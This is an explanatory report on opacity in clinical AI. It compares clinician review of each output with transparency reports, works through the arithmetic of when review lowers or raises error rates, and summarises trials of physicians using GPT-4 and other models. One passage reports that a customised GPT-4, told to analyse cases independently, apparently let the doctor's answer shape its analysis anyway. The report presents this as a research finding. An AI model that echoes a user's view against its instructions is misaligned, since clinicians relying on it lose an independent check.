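# Human review and transparency reporting as remedies for opaque clinical AI

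## Why clinical AI is hard to inspect, and what the two remedies promise

Clinical AI is software that has learned patterns from medical data and applies them to diagnosing, predicting or treating disease. Hospitals use it to look for tumours on scans, to warn that a patient may be developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and to draft messages to patients. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, listed more than 1,400 AI-enabled devices, according to *Artificial intelligence in oncology* (Colliver, Parisini and colleagues, 2026).

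Clinicians, patients and regulators who depend on clinical AI tools often cannot find out how a tool reaches its outputs or how well it performs. This problem is called opacity, and a tool with hidden workings is commonly called a black box. The two remedies proposed most often are human-in-the-loop review and transparency reports, and the European Union's AI Act requires versions of both. In human-in-the-loop review, a clinician (the reviewer) must accept, change or reject each AI output before it takes effect. A transparency report is a structured document, available to the public or to customers, that describes how developers built and tested a system, how it performs and how people should use it.

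### Four sources of opacity

In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity: deliberate concealment, users' lack of technical knowledge, and a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning and the way people reason. *Data over dialogue* (2025) applies these to medicine. Hospitals sometimes face a fourth problem, which is that nobody has properly measured how well a tool works, or nobody has published the result.

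Clinical AI models are hard to inspect because they are complex. A neural network learns by adjusting numerical weights, often millions of them, until its outputs fit the training examples. A doctor who looked through those weights would not learn why the model called one mole malignant and another benign, and neither would the model's designers, according to Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*. The order of the training examples can also change the finished model. Size is only part of the problem, because experts can sometimes read a model's decision rules and still not understand them, as Rai, Sharma and Silcox point out in *Accountability, Secrecy, and Innovation in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Software*. *When is AI "just another innovation"?* notes that a model can perform well overall even when the path from input to output is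 hard to inspect.

Some clinical AI is hard to inspect because companies choose to keep it secret. Rai and colleagues interviewed 26 investors, developers and health care buyers in the United States, and every investor and developer named training data as a key competitive asset. They would share summary statistics about the data but not the data itself, and all but one would withhold it from the FDA too, unless the agency required access before a product could reach the market. One small developer wanted to hide even the number of layers in its network from the FDA. Companies have legal reasons for secrecy, since Supreme Court rulings in 2012 and 2014 cast doubt on patents for diagnostic methods and for software, and trade-secret law, the main alternative, protects only what the owner keeps secret. Secrecy is also more valuable when a model is complicated, because rivals find it harder to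 copy from the outside.

Those interviews predate today's language models, but buyers still learn little about how clinical AI is built. *When Innovation Leaves People Behind* reports that National Health Service purchasing rules in Britain require evidence of safety and effectiveness, but not full disclosure of datasets, training procedures or model design. Hospitals therefore rely on the manufacturers' own evidence.

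Full disclosure would not help a clinician who cannot understand what the developer discloses. Price writes in *Regulating Black-Box Medicine* that patients, providers and insurers lack both the proprietary information and the expertise to pick out good algorithms. Lack of training is easy to confuse with complexity, but only the first can be fixed by teaching. A course in statistics would let a doctor follow a validation study, but no amount of training would let anyone follow millions of weights.

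Evidence on clinical AI is missing partly because of secrecy. In oesophageal cancer pathology, most studies test performance on data the developers assembled, and independent replication is scarce. *AI-driven pathology in esophageal cancer* attributes the lack of large-scale external validation, which means testing a model on patients from places or periods not covered by its development data, to intellectual property restrictions and patient privacy clauses. Rai and colleagues found that some buyers may accept scores from part of the developer's own data, set aside before training. That part shares the scanners, record-keeping habits and patient mix of the rest, so a good score on it is weak evidence of how the model will perform at another hospital. American hospitals widely adopted the sepsis warning model made by Epic, a health record software company, when little independent evidence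 on it was public.

### What the accuracy figures mean

Evidence on a clinical AI tool's performance usually consists of a few percentages. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the tool does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition.

Suppose a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity monitors 1,000 inpatients, 20 of whom have sepsis. It flags 16 of the 20, but also 98 of the 980 patients without sepsis. Only 16 of its 114 alerts are correct, a positive predictive value of 14%. On a ward where 200 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, the same tool raises 160 correct alerts and 80 false ones. Its positive predictive value rises to 67%, although its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged.

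Accuracy, the share of all patients the tool classifies correctly, can mislead badly when a disease is rare. On the first ward, a tool that never raised an alert would be 98% accurate.

A clinician facing an alert mostly wants to know its positive predictive value. Developers cannot give a single value for all hospitals because it depends on how common the disease is among local patients. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, which draws on interviews with potential users, suggests that vendors answer "How good is the algorithm?" with figures such as accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. These figures are useful, but a hospital has to combine them with its own disease rates before a reviewer can judge how far to believe an alert.

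### Reviewing, monitoring and setting limits

"Human oversight" covers arrangements that require very different amounts of human work. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists three of them: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command.

*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) illustrates the difference with examples from clinical trials. A person is in the loop when software picks candidates for a trial and a researcher checks the selection. A person is on the loop when software processes reports of non-serious side effects by itself, while someone monitors its work and steps in for cases it cannot handle, such as a report whose seriousness is unclear. A person in command has authority over what the system is for and can set its limits, but does not necessarily see individual outputs.

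The labels for human oversight are easy to confuse. Kandikatla and Radeljić define human-in-command as governance-level authority, but their example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects the AI's safety predictions, which is human-in-the-loop work. A hospital that used the labels as loosely could claim human oversight of a tool whose outputs nobody checks before they reach a patient.

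Some clinical AI already runs without a reviewer. IDx-DR, an autonomous diagnostic system that detects eye damage from diabetes, is in regulated clinical use (Aldosari, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, 2026). Utah became the first US state to let a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor. Its medical board wants the pilot stopped (Constantin, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, 2026). State officials had to waive existing legal requirements to allow the pilot, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026). The European Commission's rule is that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

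### Documentation and explanation

A transparency report describes a whole system, while an explanation covers a single output, such as why the tool flagged a particular mole. People often use the word "transparency" for both, which causes a lot of confusion. A report might show that a skin cancer tool misses one melanoma in five and that its developers trained it mostly on light skin, without explaining why it flagged that mole. An explanation might highlight the mole's ragged border without telling the dermatologist how often the tool misses melanomas.

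Most explanation tools work after the fact. A second program estimates which parts of the input mattered most to the output, as when a saliency map colours the influential regions of a scan. Critics object that such explanations only approximate what the model did, and one study that Hatherley and colleagues cite found that they can look reassuring even for an untrained model. Hatherley and colleagues still defend them, with some evidence. In an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues, teams of radiologists and AI identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with saliency maps than without them. Hatherley and colleagues also recommend accompanying the explanation with the information a transparency report contains, namely the system's reliability, training data and known weak spots.

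Colliver and colleagues prefer to build the explanation into the model. A concept bottleneck model first estimates features that oncologists already use, such as a tumour's stage and grade, and then bases its treatment recommendation on those estimates. If the model estimates grade 1 but pathology shows grade 2, the oncologist can correct the grade, and the recommendation updates. Few clinics use such models so far.

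The cancer professionals in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* disagreed about how much they need to see of a model's workings. Some stressed the need to understand how it reaches its decisions.

### The case for a reviewer

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) calls the clinician the "final filter". Ideally, according to its brief, this arrangement combines the efficiency of AI with human judgement and knowledge of context. Khan and Ewuoso (2024) give an example in *Epistemic (in)justice, social identity and the Black Box problem in patient care*. An AI might suggest a blood transfusion, a standard treatment for anaemia, for a patient who is a Jehovah's Witness and may refuse blood. A reviewer who knows the patient can catch the problem without understanding the model.

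The other professional argument is that an injured patient needs someone who can be held accountable for the mistake, and software cannot be. *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 doctors and nurses in Germany about systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. It sums up one theme as "delegating action without delegating responsibility".

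Putting a clinician's name on the output does not ensure accountability. Khan and Ewuoso argue that responsibility requires both control over an action and awareness of what one is doing, and a doctor who approves a black box's recommendation may have neither. Kandikatla and Radeljić relay a warning about a "moral crumple zone", in which people near the machine absorb the blame for failures they could not have foreseen. Human review makes the system accountable only when the reviewer had a fair chance of spotting the error.

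Patients' wishes also matter. Colliver and colleagues surveyed 475 people in the UK online, 85% of them current or former cancer patients. Only 3% completely trusted AI to make accurate and unbiased healthcare decisions, and 16% did not trust it at all. For diagnosis, 33% did not want AI to assist or were unsure, and 36% felt the same about treatment. When asked what would make AI more acceptable, 84% chose an assurance that healthcare professionals remain involved, the most popular option. Next was evidence that the tool had passed testing and was safe, which 70% chose, and 61% chose a clear explanation of how the AI works.

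Colliver and colleagues conclude that patients are asking for a human in the loop. That slightly overstates what the 84% shows, since a doctor who monitors the tool, or who discusses its result with the patient afterwards, also "remains involved". The written comments support the conclusion more directly, because roughly a third of the people who described a concern asked, unprompted, for a human professional to stay in control and check the AI's output. The survey is good evidence of what these patients want, but it cannot show whether review makes their care safer.

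### The case for a report

The case for documentation starts with the information people need to make choices. Khan and Ewuoso argue that clinicians cannot pass on information they do not have, and that patients cannot make an informed decision without it. Hospitals also need it to choose between products. Comfort with AI seems to go with understanding it. In the oncology survey, 32% of people who reported no understanding of AI in cancer care were comfortable with AI-assisted diagnosis, compared with 93% of those who reported a good understanding. But respondents rated their own understanding, and people who already like AI may read more about it.

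Documentation also lets outsiders check the developer's work. The European Commission wants developers to record how they gathered and labelled data, which algorithm they used and what the system decided, so that internal and external auditors can assess the system and make their evaluations available. Rai and colleagues see secrecy as the best target for reform because, unlike complexity, it is a behaviour that law can change. For low- and moderate-risk tools, they would generally settle for rigorous public performance data plus summaries of the training data, training process and model, which developers could release without losing their incentive to innovate. For riskier tools, they want the FDA and buyers to ask for results on completely independent data.

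One objection is that medicine has always relied on opaque experts. A radiologist who recognises a lesion at a glance often cannot say how. The education researchers Bearman and Ajjawi conclude that clinicians should learn to work with opacity and stop trying to see inside the black box. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* accepts the premise but denies that the conclusion holds for clinical diagnosis, partly because doctors can question a colleague and hold that colleague to account. A transparency report can replace some of that questioning, at least about track record.

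### What each remedy can reach

Neither remedy touches all four sources of opacity, and neither makes a complex model readable.

| Source of opacity | Clinician who reviews each output | Transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Model stays unreadable; the reviewer may still catch an output that clashes with other facts about the patient | Model stays unreadable; measured performance can justify relying on it anyway |
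| Trade secrecy | No relief | Direct relief, as far as the developer discloses |
| Users' lack of training | No relief; review presupposes training | Some relief if the writing is plain |
| Missing evidence | Little relief, unless the hospital records and studies the reviewer's corrections | Exposes the gap; only new testing fills it |

The remedies also depend on each other. A reviewer who knows nothing about a tool can only rubber-stamp its output or reject it, as Colliver and colleagues put it. A reviewer on the first sepsis ward described above would treat alerts quite differently after learning that about six in seven are false, but someone has to test the tool and document the result to provide that figure.

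A transparency report has no effect until a reader acts on it, and few readers may do so. One large developer told Rai and colleagues that only a "small minority" of buyers wanted details of the model, and several interviewees doubted that the FDA had the capacity to examine full training data. The most obvious reader is the clinician reviewing the AI's output at the bedside. AHRQ cautions that clinicians do not always review effectively or consistently. It adds that automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough scrutiny, is a particular risk under time pressure and heavy workload. Hospitals often adopt AI to relieve these pressures.

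## When a human check lowers the error rate and when it raises it

A reviewer can miss an error in an AI's output or replace a correct output with a wrong decision. Discussions of human oversight mostly concern missed errors, but the errors that reviewers introduce count just as much. Because of these, review by a competent clinician can result in more errors than the AI would have made alone.

### The arithmetic of review

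Let e be the share of AI outputs that are wrong. The detection rate, d, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the wrongful override rate, w, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer replaces with a wrong decision. The errors left after review are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer introduced:

final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)w

Review helps if it removes more errors than it adds, so ed has to be larger than (1 − e)w. Rearranged, the condition is:

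d/w > (1 − e)/e

The right-hand side is the odds that an output is correct. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, correcting 40% of the wrong ones and wrongly overriding 5% of the correct ones. If 200 outputs are wrong (e = 20%), the reviewer corrects 80 of them and introduces errors in 40 of the 800 correct ones. That leaves 160 errors, so the error rate falls from 20% to 16%. If only 100 are wrong (e = 10%), the reviewer corrects 40 and introduces 45 new errors, so the error rate rises to 10.5%. This reviewer breaks even when the AI is wrong one time in nine.

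A more accurate AI is therefore harder for a reviewer to improve on. The ratio d/w has to exceed 9 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, 19 at 5% and 49 at 2%. A reviewer who wrongly overrides 5% of correct outputs would raise a 2% error rate to 4.9%, even if they caught every AI error.

An override counts towards d only if it replaces a wrong output with the right one. That is automatic when the output is a yes or a no, but when it is one diagnosis out of hundreds, a reviewer can notice a problem and still choose another wrong diagnosis.

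Real values of e and d are sometimes available. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, the AI disagreed with the reference standard in 12% of cases. Readers followed it in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality and 76% of the cases where it raised a false alarm, so they detected between 24% and 30% of its errors. At those rates, they would improve on the AI only if they wrongly overruled fewer than about 3% or 4% of its correct outputs. The AI clearly helped the readers, whose score for telling normal from abnormal (the area under the curve) rose from 68.9% to 90.0%, but that increase doesn't show whether the readers improved on the AI.

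### Weighing errors by harm

The formula counts every error as equally bad, which is rarely true in medicine. To allow for harm, multiply the required ratio by the harm of a typical wrongful override divided by the harm of a typical uncorrected AI error:

d/w > (1 − e)/e × (harm per wrongful override ÷ harm per uncorrected AI error)

In the earlier example, the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and the reviewer corrects 40 errors and introduces 45. Suppose the AI's errors are missed tumours, the reviewer's are unnecessary follow-up scans, and a missed tumour does ten times the harm of an unnecessary scan. If an unnecessary scan counts as one unit of harm, review prevents 400 units and adds 45, so it is well worth having even though it raises the error rate. With an AI that is wrong 2% of the time, review still prevents more harm than it adds, by 80 units to 49.

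Review can also lower the error rate while increasing total harm. Suppose the AI is wrong 20% of the time and its errors are false alarms, while the reviewer's mistaken overrides dismiss real tumours. Review lowers the error rate to 16%, but it adds 400 units of harm and prevents only 80.

A hospital's workflow partly determines which of the AI's errors a reviewer can correct. A reviewer who sees only the cases the AI flags can dismiss false alarms but, however skilled, cannot catch the cases it misses.

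Omissions are a serious problem for language models too. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025), physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions in 100 cases based on real requests from primary care doctors for specialist advice. Individual AI models made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37%. More than 80% of the models' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. A reviewer can question a drug dose shown on the screen, but an incomplete plan looks just like a complete one, so the reviewer has to think of the missing test unprompted.

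### Skill at spotting errors and willingness to override

One reviewer may catch more wrong outputs than another just by overriding the AI more often, even if both are equally good at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out faint signals, separates this ability from the tendency to override. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying the theory to people who oversee AI.

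The theory treats each output as giving the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is wrong. Wrong outputs tend to give more, but the two distributions overlap. The reviewer overrides whenever the evidence passes a personal threshold. Skill, written d′ ("d-prime", not the detection rate d), is the distance between the two distributions. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. In the standard version, where both distributions are normal curves of equal width,

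d′ = z(d) − z(w)

c = −½ [z(d) + z(w)]

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. The reviewer in the worked example has a d′ of 1.39 and a c of 0.95. A positive c means a reluctance to override. (Applied to review, the theory assumes that anyone who rightly overrides an output also finds the right answer.)

The table shows what happens if skill stays at 1.39 and only the willingness to override changes.

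| Reviewer | Detection rate | Wrongful override rate | Final error rate, AI wrong 20% | AI wrong 10% | AI wrong 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 20% | 1.3% | 17.0% | 9.1% | 2.9% |
| As in the example | 40% | 5% | 16.0% | 10.5% | 6.1% |
| Suspicious | 60% | 12.7% | 18.2% | 15.5% | 13.3% |

The suspicious reviewer catches the most AI errors but has by far the worst results in two of the three columns. Telling clinicians to be more sceptical of AI lowers their threshold for overriding it, so they catch more of its errors but also override more of its correct outputs. Only more skill or better evidence improves this trade-off.

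Reviewers at any skill level have a best threshold for overriding the AI. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard rule, which here means overriding only when the evidence is sufficiently more likely to appear with a wrong output than with a correct one. The required ratio is (1 − e)/e, the same odds as before, multiplied by the relative stakes. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time and the stakes are equal, the evidence must be 49 times as likely with a wrong output as with a correct one. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.39 who applied this rule perfectly would correct fewer than 2% of the AI's errors and lower the error rate from 2% to 1.99%, too small a gain to justify paying a doctor for the review.

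A reviewer who always used the best threshold for overriding the AI would never raise the error rate on average. But choosing that threshold requires knowing how often the AI is wrong. Reviewers often lack this figure, and a transparency report could supply it.

Ordinary evaluations can miss a shift in the threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticises studies that report only accuracy and agreement with the AI, since neither shows how much evidence people required before deciding. A hospital that tracks only how often its clinicians accept the AI's output has the same problem, because a 95% acceptance rate could reflect careful review of a good tool or no review at all.

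### What moves the two rates

A reviewer who cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones overrides both at the same rate, so d equals w. Review then helps only if the AI is wrong more than half the time. Otherwise, a reviewer needs information or ability that helps them distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones to lower the error rate.

Reviewers can catch an AI's errors partly because they make different mistakes from it. If both miss the same faint fractures, the reviewer will approve the outputs that need correcting. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, describes work by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same experimental design and equally accurate AI on several tasks. In identifying birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55%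 accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Human involvement therefore cut the AI's error rate from 27% to 10% for birds but raised it to 31% for hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

A clinician probably helps most by bringing evidence that the AI never had. In the blood transfusion example, a doctor who knows the patient's wishes can improve the decision without being a better diagnostician than the software. Someone who sees only the text that the AI saw has to interpret it better than the AI did.

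The order in which a doctor and a model assess a case affects how independent their judgments are, and either can influence the other. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) told a customised version of GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer. The transcripts suggested that the doctor's answer influenced the model's analysis anyway. When this happens, the model's agreement may reflect the doctor's answer rather than the patient's condition.

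Rarity also makes errors harder for the reviewer to catch. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports the same pattern in radiologists, who missed more cancers in everyday screening, where about 1% of cases had cancer during the study, than in a test set with many cancers. These people were looking for targets and tumours rather than AI errors, so applying the result to AI review is an extrapolation, though a natural one. It implies that d falls as the AI improves, while the ratio that d/w has to meet rises. Wrongful overrides may also fall if rarity mainly makes people less willing to flag an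 error. That would limit the damage from review, but the reviewer would also catch very little.

A reviewer needs time to gather independent evidence. Reading a scan afresh takes far longer than glancing at a highlighted region, and a clinician with thirty outputs to review in a morning will mostly glance. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) list available time, clear responsibilities, people's skills and the design of the tool among the conditions for effective oversight. They also warn that oversight can itself introduce errors.

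### Clinician plus AI against AI alone

Few studies measure d and w, except experiments that deliberately plant wrong outputs. Most studies compare the scores of clinicians alone, clinicians with AI and, sometimes, AI alone. If clinicians with AI score below the AI alone, the clinicians made the AI's answers worse on balance.

In a meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments from many fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g), with 0.2 usually called small and 0.5 medium. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The second figure averages two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In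 more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as a clinical reviewer does.

The best-known medical example is a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They gave 50 US physicians up to six diagnostic cases based on real patients and let half of the physicians use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. People have since offered many explanations, such as bad prompting or physicians sticking with their first impression, but *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested none of them.

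GPT-4 did help physicians in a companion trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). The 92 physicians had to decide what to do next for a patient, and those with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, against 35.7% for those without. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, and the authors suggest that using the chatbot may have acted as a "time out" for reflection. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, but the uncertainty in the difference between that score and the score of physicians using it extends nine points in one direction and seven in the other. The scoring did not penalize wrong answers, so longer answers may have scored higher just by covering more.

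Later trials tried to improve the collaboration. Everett and colleagues customised GPT-4 to set out where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor and to comment on both views. Doctors scored 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 87% (90% in the paper's abstract), not significantly more than either group. Among the doctors who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's opinion and fell in 12, so doctors do take good advice. Goh, Bunning and colleagues found the same in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), where accuracy on a chest pain case rose by 18 percentage points after GPT-4's advice. That trial had no AI-alone group, so it cannot show whether the doctors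 improved on the AI's answers.

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) collects results from several such studies, including one by McDuff and colleagues in which 20 physicians worked on 302 difficult published cases with a Google model. The table below shows the trials with all three scores. Scoring differs between rows, so scores can only be compared within a row.

| Study | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
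|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 diagnosis trial | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| GPT-4 management trial | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Difficult published cases (correct diagnosis in top ten) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Customised GPT-4 trial | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |

Even with newer models than these, assisted doctors still do worse than AI alone. The 2026 version of Wu and colleagues' paper includes a randomised study of 101 US physicians, who had access to GPT-5.4 for some of their cases. The doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, but worse than leading models alone. When they used the AI, they exchanged only 1.8 messages with it on average, and they often left its good recommendations out of their plans. Leaving out a correct recommendation has the same effect as wrongly overriding it, even if the doctor never explicitly rejects it. *RareLens* (2026), which tested a model for rare diseases,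 likewise reports that doctors did better with the model's help, but not as well as the model alone.

Wu and colleagues also found that if doctors had added every recommendation GPT-5.4 gave them to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the doctors and GPT-5.4 as the doctors had used it. The doctors and the model missed different things, which is when combining them should help.

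The broader evidence has not changed much either. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their meta-analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included an AI-alone score, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. The human audits of the AI agents' work were also small.

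Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that experiments make human involvement look worse than it needs to be. They found that only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis had told participants in any condition whether their answers were right. Without that feedback, people have little chance to learn where an AI is weak. In studies that gave explanations but no feedback, human–AI combinations did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). In studies that gave both explanations and feedback, combinations tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the estimate is uncertain and no study had varied feedback experimentally. The argument is plausible, but it may not help hospitals much, because a reviewer in a clinic may learn whether a diagnosis was right only weeks later, or never.

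All these studies have a weakness as evidence about human-in-the-loop review. In most of the medical trials, doctors wrote their own answers and could choose how much to consult a chatbot. A reviewer who starts from a finished AI output might drop fewer good recommendations but might also let more errors through. The trials are strong evidence that doctors don't gain a good model's full ability just by having access to it, but weaker evidence about what happens when a doctor must approve each output.

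### The argument over removing the reviewer

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026), Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argue that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at taking histories, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, human corrections will make care worse. They also expect the gap to widen, because AI is improving while doctors who rely on it may lose skills.

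Much of Emanuel and colleagues' case rests on the studies above, including the 2024 meta-analysis and the GPT-4 diagnosis trial. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary for clinicians, lists further evidence. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. In 159 simulated consultations, a Google system prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of cases and primary care physicians in 37%. Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. They expect autonomous AI in some clinical workflows by 2030. One of the four authors runs an AI clinic company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

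In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Axios, 2026), John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, said that "physicians have to be in the loop" and doubted that people with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. He may be right about what patients want, but that does not rebut the claim about accuracy.

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji, a co-author of the NOHARM study, points out that most of the evidence concerns steps in care, such as choosing a test. Decades of quality improvement in hospitals, he notes, have shown that improving these steps does not always make patients healthier. In a recent trial in Kenyan clinics, AI support improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures.

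Written cases also bias the comparison with AI alone. The doctor and the AI get the same text, which a clinician has already selected and tidied. The doctor cannot examine the patient, phone a relative or remember last year's visit, so the experiment removes the independent evidence that would make a reviewer most useful. Goh and colleagues made the same point about their diagnosis trial and warned against reading it as support for diagnosis without physician oversight. For diagnosis from a written record, though, Emanuel and colleagues have the stronger argument. Their critics would need to show that what doctors learn outside the record corrects more errors than doctors introduce, and the trials so far have not shown this.

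Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, who co-authored both GPT-4 trials by Goh and colleagues, defend a human role on different grounds. Their commentary appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026, and UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes the argument. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but argue that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and that this choice has no "correct" answer independent of the patient. Patients often differ from the people in clinical trials, or want different things, so a doctor may be right to depart from the guideline, and then "someone must answer for that deviation".

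Goh and colleagues' management paper gives the example of a hospital patient found to have a two-centimetre nodule in the upper lung, which is quite likely to be cancer. Immediate biopsy may be best for someone who is unlikely to come back. A patient who dislikes invasive procedures might have a PET scan first, and repeated imaging may be enough for someone with a short life expectancy. An AI recommendation of biopsy for all of them is not exactly wrong, but it is incomplete because it doesn't account for these differences.

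The two sides disagree about what counts as an error. Emanuel and colleagues count prescribing according to guidelines as a task at which AI can outperform doctors, while Parsons and Rodman deny that following the guideline is the right test. The error formula cannot settle this, because e has no value until someone decides which outputs are wrong. An AI could ask patients what they want, and Parsons and Rodman do not show that it would weigh the answers badly. In the management trial, GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it, on cases that experts chose because they had no clear right answer.

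Parsons and Rodman's argument about accountability does not depend on accuracy. They think a clinician who will answer for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences. They add that clinicians own a decision only if they still reason about it. A doctor who approves outputs quickly therefore satisfies neither side.

The two positions are partly compatible. A clinic could let AI make the diagnoses on which it is more accurate than the doctor, and leave the choice of treatment to the doctor and the patient. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis gives this some support, since combinations of people and AI did better when they handled different parts of a task. But the finding is exploratory, and their 2024 meta-analysis found only three experiments that assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance.

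## Experiments on whether clinicians notice wrong AI output

To measure a detection rate, researchers have to know which outputs are wrong before clinicians see them. They usually give clinicians cases with AI advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and look at how the clinicians' answers change.

### Flawed diagnoses in a trial of trained physicians

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, as well as conventional resources. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unmodified, and the other half received recommendations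 with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), the scorers gave points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the top diagnosis and the proposed next steps. A participating physician could therefore lose points for poor reasoning even with the right diagnosis.

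Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group.

These averages understate the effect of wrong recommendations, because half of the second group's cases contained no planted error. Suppose both groups did equally well on the cases without errors, and the cases with planted errors were no harder than the rest. Then physicians who received a flawed recommendation got the top diagnosis right about 62% of the time, roughly 29 percentage points less often than colleagues who received sound advice on the same cases. Some of those who still reached the right answer may have spotted the error, and others may never have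 looked at the recommendation.

Qazi and colleagues call the effect automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the ordinary effect of wrong information more than automation bias. A plausible but wrong diagnosis might mislead a physician just as much if it came from a colleague or a textbook. For these critics, automation bias is an additional readiness to accept advice because a machine produced it. The trial could not detect this additional effect because all the advice in both groups came from ChatGPT. Under its registration, a larger gap between the groups counted as stronger automation bias.

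A better design would give two groups of physicians the same wrong recommendations, attributed to an AI in one group and to a colleague in the other. A third group would get no advice. Suppose the unaided physicians scored 80%, those misled by a colleague 65% and those misled by the AI 60%. Wrong information would account for 15 points of the loss and the AI label for another 5. The researchers should also repeat the comparison with correct recommendations, since physicians who follow AI more readily would benefit more when it is right. All this would take a much larger trial. According to the registration, an estimated 50 physicians would be enough to detect a difference of 8 points, but the extra effect of the label could easily be smaller than that.

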